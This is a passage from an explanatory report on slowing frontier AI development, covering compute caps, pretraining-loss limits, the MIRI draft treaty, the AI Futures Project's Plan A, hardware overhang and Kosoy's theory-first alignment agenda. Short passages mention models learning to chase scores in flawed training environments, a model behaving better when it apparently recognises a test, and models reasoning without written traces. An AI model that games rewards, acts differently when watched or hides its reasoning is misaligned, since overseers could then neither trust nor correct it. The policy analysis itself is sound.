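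The AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid much of the problem of telling safety research from capability research. Companies would devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, and would publish the code and results of that research with a few exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be funding research that its competitors could use. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would start with a 5% minimum for safety and raise it only if the research turned out to be useful.

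#### How companies could cheat

In a longer version of the compute plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic accounting. They worry most about attacks such as moving capability work to outside firms' chips or classifying it as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, because managers can resolve every doubtful case in the company's favor. Some customers also forbid the company to keep records of their conversations with a model, which makes it harder to confirm that they are real customers.

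Dean and Larsen believe stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6% of computing power, even under strong pressure. A company under a 15% cap could then still use 21% of its computing power for capabilities. They would also put the figures into a company's financial disclosures, where false statements carry legal liability, giving its chief executive and board a personal reason to check them.

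Anthropic has begun voluntarily publishing some relevant numbers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Outsiders still need an auditor to verify the figures.

A compute cap slows AI research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment has its main effect once AI does most of that research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The difference seems small enough to them that they would support whichever policy governments were more willing to adopt.

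### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the models themselves. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it new text and record the probability *p* it assigns to each actual next token. *Pretraining loss* is the average of −log *p*, and *perplexity* is the exponential of the loss; lower values of both are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

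Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models through their written reasoning. He argues that better prediction is the source of most of what AI models can do. A limit on loss would therefore restrain general ability, including abilities that nobody has thought to test. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on test text taken from OpenAI's own code.

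The frontier may be close to that range. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. If the recent rate continues, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model, and 0.68 after about four months. The trend may not hold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI concedes its test text is small.

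#### Kaplan's objections

Replying on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches it to reason, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared models with similar losses using Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch AI index, on which higher scores mean more capable models. 机器之心 gives the figures:

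| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss differently, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. These models are not exceptions. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

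Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training winds down, train toward a somewhat different objective, or leave the test text in a format the model handles badly. The finished product might be just as good, and customers never see the loss. But a developer that wants to lower a broad capability score has to sell a worse model or lie about it. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages performance on a known text.

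Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their loss figures. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. An unadjusted limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic at a lower level of ability than OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy and that they had not yet proposed a specific rule.

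Finally, a limit on pretraining alone might lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a model can learn to chase the score if one of them awards points incorrectly. The company has linked some recent incidents to flawed environments. Among four Claude models that went through later training together, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated audits, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But four models from one company are little evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly for that reason.

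A risk on the other side is that as loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which weakens one of the main ways people monitor them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will also improve. They may, but they still won't be able to read unwritten reasoning.

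The two proposals are closer than the dispute suggests. Pachocki allowed for other measurements from the start, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research has been automated. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post raised an objection that applies to both. If a rule limits only the models that companies train, researchers can keep discovering better algorithms in the meantime, and capabilities can jump when the rule ends or a rival steals their work. Caps on research address this problem more directly.

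### Months, a year or many years

Amodei rejects a full pause but hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work. If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would add only a few months, so his other measures would have to supply most of the extra time.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year for slower development by acting alone. It puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because it relies heavily on American work. If China came too close, the United States could speed up again. American companies could also use the year to improve their security. Without better security, racing ahead might just produce more powerful models for China to steal, and the effective lead could end up shorter than it would have been with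 slower development.

Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, sees a domestic slowdown as a way to gain time to negotiate an international agreement. In Lifland's reading, Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough to make the risk very small. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. A domestic slowdown could be almost enough if one or two more years of work on current models would nearly solve alignment, but it would only postpone the danger if the work takes ten years.

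The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. In its first plan, members' median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately. They agreed on running moderate trials because governments and auditors need practice before the rules become urgent. By November, Lifland was calling for companies to start pacing as soon as possible.

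### Who should set the pace

Karpf objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone develops AI. That company may choose limits that suit its own products, and even a sincere one answers to its investors before the public. The dispute over loss shows how easily limits can favor one company, since an apparently neutral formula could have stopped one earlier than another. Embedded evaluators only partly address this problem. METR reserved the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted its report and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but Anthropic could still remove the evidence.

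Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, despite expecting "many huge problems", because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But an official who dislikes a company could abuse that power by declaring its models too risky, and the bias would be hard to prove. A cap that sets the same percentage for every company leaves less room for favoritism and is easier to challenge in court if an official applies it unfairly. However, it also makes the most careful developer slow down as much as the most reckless one.

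## International halts: enforcing them and ending them

A cap on American companies does not bind developers elsewhere and still lets capabilities improve. Under a *halt*, governments enforce a stop to frontier capability work, ideally everywhere, and state a condition for resuming it. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer did.

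More recently proposed halts would last far longer. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until it performs well. Developers do not write the model's goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it would do in situations unlike its training. If a superintelligent system had goals that conflicted with human survival, people would not get a second attempt at building one safely.

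*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, advises against merely keeping open the option to stop later. It calls the situation "already clearly out-of-hand" and says that waiting is unlikely to make this much clearer before it is too late. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one of the treaty's writers adds that nobody knows where the danger begins, so stopping soon is safer than continuing up to that point. This is a good reason for a safety margin, but it does not establish how wide the margin should be. The same argument would have supported stopping in 2023, when Amodei thinks researchers could have done little with the time.

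### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's proposal, with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their case does not rely on the book's claim that extinction is nearly certain. The halt they propose could last decades, but people could keep using existing models.

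The rules for training depend on how many operations a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10^24 | Illegal, with possible exceptions for work such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Illegal |

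The 10^24 limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The last rule exists because developers have already published the weights of many powerful models. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they can prevent large-scale efforts to improve them.

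To enforce these limits, governments must know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. A cluster that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a forbidden run on unregistered chips would be slow. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward. That looks feasible because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes a machine essential to producing them.

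Inspectors at the declared facilities would have to distinguish training from inference. They could install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the data links between chips, since training needs much faster links than inference. If they could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring built into the chips could eventually replace some of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take two to five years to develop.

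This scheme largely assumes that running existing models is harmless. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to do research that would bring superintelligence much closer, and warned that monitoring would become harder if that changed. It has at least partly changed, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. A halt that began in 2027 would also have to control what existing models were working on, and nobody knows how difficult that would be.

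An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Any member country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and once the council approved it, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But because approval requires consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this by protecting whistleblowers, including through asylum, and by supporting both countries' intelligence work. Blocking an inspection would also raise suspicion, but would not reveal what was inside the site.

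A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It would remain subject to the sabotage and military action that the agreement permits as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such threats can fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, starts from a similar deal but proposes a different use for the delay. The group presents its Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

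The deal begins with a temporary pause, in which both governments declare their computing power and all new training stops while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, they pause again and put vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment inside guarded data centers. This second pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". At its fastest, the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year.

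Under the plan, companies must publish how they train frontier models, but not the weights. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, calls publication the main way to decide what to regulate. Governments see each other's research, object to whatever alarms them, and perhaps agree to ban it. Publication also lets outside researchers find dangerous practices and hidden biases, and it reduces the profit from being first to discover a better algorithm.

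*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor each other but gives no procedure for making decisions. The omission matters more for Plan A than for a full stop. A deadlock under the MIRI draft leaves the existing limits in place. Plan A requires the two governments to keep agreeing on how fast to raise the ceiling, and a government that wants to move faster may treat a deadlock as a reason to leave.

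The plan is also meant to make progress reversible. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centers without attacking its homeland. The chips need a regular encrypted signal from the rival to keep working. The group calls this *Mutually Assured Compute Destruction*. It resembles the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described, except that both countries set it up together in advance.

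In July the group put the chance that Plan A or something like it would happen at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimated about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if such a plan did happen. That is more pessimistic than the estimate of a 95% chance of a great future under a well-executed Plan A, perhaps because governments may not execute it well.

### Slow development or a full stop

The AI Futures Project also describes a full stop, called Plan S, which it thinks might be better than Plan A. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say Plan S is better if the deal is likely to last and building more capable AI early in the deal would add little to safety, or do more harm than good. They say Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and building more capable AI early would be both helpful and safe.

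The test does not settle cases where the deal is fragile and early scaling is also dangerous. A full stop may then collapse before anyone has solved alignment, while slow development may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think even a well-implemented Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. They mainly compare it to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* recounts how tensions over Ukraine led to the last one's suspension in 2023, before it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI treaty will also end someday, the argument goes, countries should use it to make progress on safety while relations are good, or they will return to the same race under worse conditions.

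START lasted three decades, so it is weak evidence that an AI treaty would collapse within one. Suppose an AI treaty's chance of collapsing is the same every year. If its average life is thirty years, it has a 72% chance of surviving for ten years and a 37% chance of surviving for thirty. If its average life is ten years, those chances fall to 37% and 5%. A treaty too fragile for Plan S would therefore probably also fail before Plan A was finished, unless the rapid growth under Plan A gave countries a stronger reason to stay. However, AI treaties may be less stable than START, because breaking one could bring a decisive advantage, which a few extra nuclear warheads could not.

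### Covert projects

Either kind of deal can fail if somebody secretly continues developing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of Plan A, governments could find 98.5% of existing chips through sales records, inspections and the power use of large data centers, and a covert project using the remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Public knowledge falls far short of 98.5%. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 10–20% of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters in early 2025, and only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. Governments can demand records that researchers cannot, but those records may omit smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

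Smaller sites are harder to find, but they have less computing power. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each cluster would be to detect and how long it would take to reach their limit.

| Hidden cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Operations in a year | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 3×10^27 | Easily |
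| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3×10^26 | Probably easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3×10^25 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 3×10^24 | With difficulty |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform more operations in a year than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. Its operators would still need skilled researchers, good data and many experiments, so the chips alone would not let them match frontier models. But several sites of about 1,000 chips each could together be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that governments could find sites that small. They argue that the number of unmonitored chips determines the risk, so finding 98.5% of chips is less reassuring if the total is very large.

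A covert project gains more under a full stop than under slow development. If legal AI stays at the level of 2027, a secret team that makes steady progress will be far ahead by 2040. Under Plan A, the same team would probably still be behind the legal projects, but it could copy the algorithms they publish. The group therefore wants most progress to come from larger training runs, which require giant data centers that a covert team cannot copy.

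### Better algorithms

A fixed cap on training also weakens as algorithms improve. If the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* operations achieves what takes *C* × *g*^*t* today. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year. The table shows what their limit of 10^24 operations would permit at that rate, and at twofold and sixfold.

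| Time since the cap began | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2×10^24 | 3×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| 3 years | 8×10^24 | 3×10^25 | 2×10^26 |
| 5 years | 3×10^25 | 2×10^26 | 8×10^27 |
| 8 years | 3×10^26 | 7×10^27 | 2×10^30 |

If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a legal training run could achieve after three years what takes about 2×10^26 operations today. At threefold a year, this would take nearly five years, and at twofold, nearly eight. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that only about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026. A cap set well below the frontier could therefore permit models as capable as today's best within a few years.

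The coalition could keep lowering the cap. To offset three years of sixfold annual progress, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 5×10^21 operations, which 16 unregistered H100s could perform in less than four days. Governments would then need to monitor much smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower the cap immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore let the halt weaken by refusing to approve lower caps.

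Slowing algorithmic progress is much more effective than starting with a lower cap. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, an initial cap ten times lower gains only about 1.3 years. If a ban on research reduced progress to 10% a year, it would take about 56 years to weaken the cap as much as three years of sixfold progress would. This is the main argument for banning research as well as large training runs.

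The MIRI draft would restrict research on general-purpose training methods, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. Each country would penalize violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could monitor that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. Officials also could not learn from interviews what AI agents are discovering, unless somebody monitors the agents.

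A ban on AI research would have legal precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The ban would raise the same question for a much larger field, in which most of the relevant knowledge is already public.

Plan A leaves researchers free to discuss their ideas and asks governments to ban only dangerous uses of them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this a fatal weakness, because someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks,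 though it was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such an algorithm, each could secretly use it, so secrecy might not keep the deal stable either.

This problem is more urgent if progress would stay fast without large experiments. Another commenter guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case a cap would slow it considerably even without a research ban. But some progress comes in sudden jumps. The transformer alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden leaps which work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare. Their rarity is more reassuring for a halt of a few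 years than for one of several decades, over which even a rare discovery becomes likely.

### Overhang

Chips and algorithms that accumulate during a slowdown allow a sudden jump when it ends. Davidson makes this criticism in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought), where he compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times faster than in 2030, and in 2040 it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The 2040 figure is a large extrapolation, but even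 two weeks would give other governments very little time to respond. A country that broke the deal could also start using every published algorithm that the others had agreed not to use.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says the plan's answer to this objection is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Davidson doubts that it would work because inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models elsewhere. The violator might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism and prepared to defend its data centers.

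His greatest doubt is whether the other country would carry out its threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country does not attack because its rival would strike back. Here the same fear would protect the violator, since China could not destroy American data centers without losing its own. To keep the violator from quickly rebuilding, the destruction would also have to include chip factories and robot-run industry, which might make up most of the physical economy by 2040. China would also fall further behind, because in the scenario it has a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much in the stored chips that would survive.

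Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before a person could stop it.

How much overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. If the risk is only 10%, because shortages of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Davidson is still sympathetic to the plan, but he leans toward the reverse order, starting with a ban on new data centers and chip factories while capabilities rise slowly through better software. Software advances leak more easily to covert projects and may produce models whose reasoning is harder to read. But governments could add chips later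 if needed, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

The MIRI draft produces less overhang because it restricts research on algorithms and chip design and lets the council limit how many chips factories make each year. But existing chips would keep running, so a country that broke the agreement could start a large training run almost immediately.

### Dismantling chip production

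Governments could prevent such a quick restart by removing the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They chose monitoring instead because they think it would be sufficient, and because it preserves the benefits of existing AI.

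One reader used the idea to answer the comparison with START. Governments could destroy many of the chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them, and then disperse the teams that know how to build more. The race would then not restart as soon as the treaty ended. If a treaty lasted thirty years and rebuilding took another ten, the halt would in effect last forty.

The reader expected little damage outside the AI industry, which seems optimistic. Some of the same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips, and losing the most advanced factories would hold back many products unrelated to AI. Dismantling would also make each hidden chip more valuable, since legal projects would have few chips. Algorithms could still improve, so the remaining chips would gradually become more dangerous.

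A less drastic version would severely limit the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. One contributor to Plan A guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on that research, and would leave less hardware for a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### Where US–China talks stand

In late 2026 the United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed on anything close to a halt. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails"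 but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to their agreement, starting with joint declarations and secure communication between officials. The incident channel is a step of this kind. Later steps include declaring data centers, giving notice of large training runs and testing ways to verify how chips are used. The reported results of the talks include none of these later steps.

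China has some reason to stay in a verified deal, because it is behind and the deal would keep the United States from extending its lead. Davidson sees this as a drawback, because Plan A would let China nearly catch up in both chips and algorithms, giving it a better chance of winning if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This would not require trust at the outset, and it would also slow China to the extent that Chinese progress relies on American work.

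### Conditions for resuming

The MIRI agreement would have no expiration date. Scher and colleagues don't specify exactly when it should be lifted, but suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of solving problems over several years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also suggest that governments should have strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project through which to resume development cautiously. The conditions might also cover unemployment or the concentration of power. In 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that similarly called for prohibiting superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus on its safety.

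These conditions are sensible but hard to turn into a test. Success in aligning models below the 10^24 limit might reveal little about systems far above it, and larger experiments would need an exception. It is also unclear how many scientists must agree to form a consensus. Because the Executive Council can change the agreement only by consensus, either the United States or China could stop it from lifting the restrictions. The halt could then become indefinite postponement without anyone choosing it.

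A halt could also end too early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a covert project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Better verification would help by giving leaders more reason to believe that nobody else was close.

Plan A divides the decision into many smaller steps, with governments raising the ceiling as their confidence grows. Even after they decide that their AI systems are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they can wait longer before allowing superintelligence. A halt based on the MIRI draft could end similarly, with the cap rising perhaps tenfold at a time and new tests after each increase. Inspectors would have to stay in the data centers throughout, because lifting every limit at once would let developers use all the chips and algorithms accumulated during the halt.

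## What to do during a halt: alignment theory or human enhancement

The proposed conditions for ending a halt assume that alignment research will progress during it. Kosoy would leave this research to mathematicians, and Yudkowsky to people more intelligent than anyone now alive. Neither plan requires more capable AI in the meantime, but each requires a halt long enough to carry it out.

### From theory to an AI defense system

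Kosoy's theory-first strategy has five steps:

1. Stop all other work on AI capabilities, as far as possible.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of intelligent agents until it supports alignment methods that deserve high confidence. Solve the problems in an order that leaves results useful for capabilities until last.
3. Test the theory with experiments that would do minimal harm if it contained errors or if its assumptions failed in practice.
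4. If a test reveals a problem, return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, run gradually more ambitious tests until an AI defense system is ready to deploy.

Incrementalists also test their work and revise it when it fails, but they start with a capable system and then look for a way to align it. Under Kosoy's strategy, researchers must explain why a design should be safe before anyone builds a powerful version. Early on, they might put a small agent in a simulated world and check whether it learns its user's wishes as quickly as the theory predicts. If the theory is wrong, the agent's failure does no harm.

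The ordering in step 2 is hard to stick to, because a theory of how agents learn may also help people build better learners. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding request for her research group CORAL, lists three main areas of current work. One is a theory of how algorithms can exploit the fact that complicated things consist of simpler parts, which could make learning exponentially more efficient. Another could produce a formal account of recursive self-improvement. Alignment may well require both, but they also look useful for capabilities.

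### What the theory has to prove

Kosoy's research program, described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI. It also does well only on average across the worlds it considers, so it might do badly in ours.

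Kosoy therefore looks for *regret bounds*. A learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the relevant facts from the start, and a regret bound is a proof that this loss stays below some limit in every environment of a given kind. For an AI meant to learn human values, such a bound would show how much it must observe and whether that is practical.

Irreversible mistakes make these bounds hard to prove. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two identical doors, which then locks behind it. One leads to a room where it earns a point every round, and the other to a room where it earns nothing. Over *T* rounds, it earns on average *T*/2 fewer points than it would have behind the better door, however well it learns. Kosoy calls such situations *traps*. Real life has many traps, but the regret bounds for most practical algorithms assume there are none.

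Another difficulty is that the world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent could hold, especially if the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. Standard theory usually assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. In Kosoy's alternative, *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis may describe only part of the world, and the agent prepares for the worst case among the possibilities the hypothesis leaves open.

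#### A regret bound from October 2026

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) proved a regret bound for a simple problem of this kind. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and receives a reward each time. In a *robust* bandit problem, even the true hypothesis gives only a range of possible results for each arm, and an adversary picks from that range.

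For example, suppose arm A's average reward is between 0.4 and 0.9 and arm B's is between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who knew these ranges could guarantee an average reward of 0.5 by always playing B. Kosoy and Pathak compare that guarantee with the reward of a learner that does not know the ranges. If *V* is the best guaranteed average, regret over *T* rounds is *TV* minus the learner's expected total reward.

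The algorithm tracks which average results each arm could produce, given the results so far, and plays the arm whose worst result looks best. If the actual results differ too much from its predictions, it updates its record and chooses again, which happens only about log *T* times in *T* rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret grows no faster than √*T*, and no algorithm can do better. With 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round is therefore about ten times smaller. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

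The result holds when the arms and outcomes form balls in ordinary space and linear formulas connect them. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the formulas are slightly more complicated. Kosoy and Pathak found an example in which finding the best arm is easy for someone who knows the truth, but learning it is still hard. An efficient algorithm might do well on the cases that occur in practice, but then the theory would have to explain what makes those cases easy.

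The bandit problem also has no traps, since playing one arm never makes the others unavailable. Kosoy and Pathak call the work a small step toward solving alignment.

#### The target

Kosoy ultimately wants a far more ambitious guarantee. She would consider an AI aligned if it approximately maximized its user's expected utility, which is how much the user wants each outcome, weighted by its probability according to the user's own beliefs. The AI could still know much more than the user by gathering evidence. But if it started from very different beliefs, the same evidence might lead it to conclusions the user would never have accepted.

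Her candidate design is *Physicalist Superimitation*. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which computations the universe is running, which of them are agents, and which agent is its user. It might recognize the user as the agent it interacted with closely and directly when it first started running. It would then infer what that person wanted before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing their wishes. Finally, it would choose the plan with the highest expected utility across all hypotheses.

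Researchers still have to work out the mathematics of these steps. Kosoy has proposed a formula for how much a system behaves like an agent, and she conjectured that an ideal agent's behavior essentially determines its goals. The conjecture is false as stated, though another version may hold. She thinks the case for a general theory of agents is much stronger than for this particular design, and she expects the theory to help analyze other alignment methods too.

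### If the halt is incomplete

Kosoy says that the theory-first strategy keeps some of its safety benefit if a few developers continue in secret, because leaked theory is less dangerous than leaked capabilities. This shows that theorists do limited harm when a halt has gaps, but it doesn't show that their strategy still protects anyone. The extra years that a partial halt gives theorists may accomplish little if the theory is half finished when somebody builds unaligned transformative AI. Kosoy does see some value in knowing the theory without calculating anything, just as an engineer who understands heat and entropy reasons better about engines. But Gillen, who works on the theory of agents at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026, thinks in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. For that reason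 among others, Gillen generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

### Doubts about the theory

#### It may be impossible

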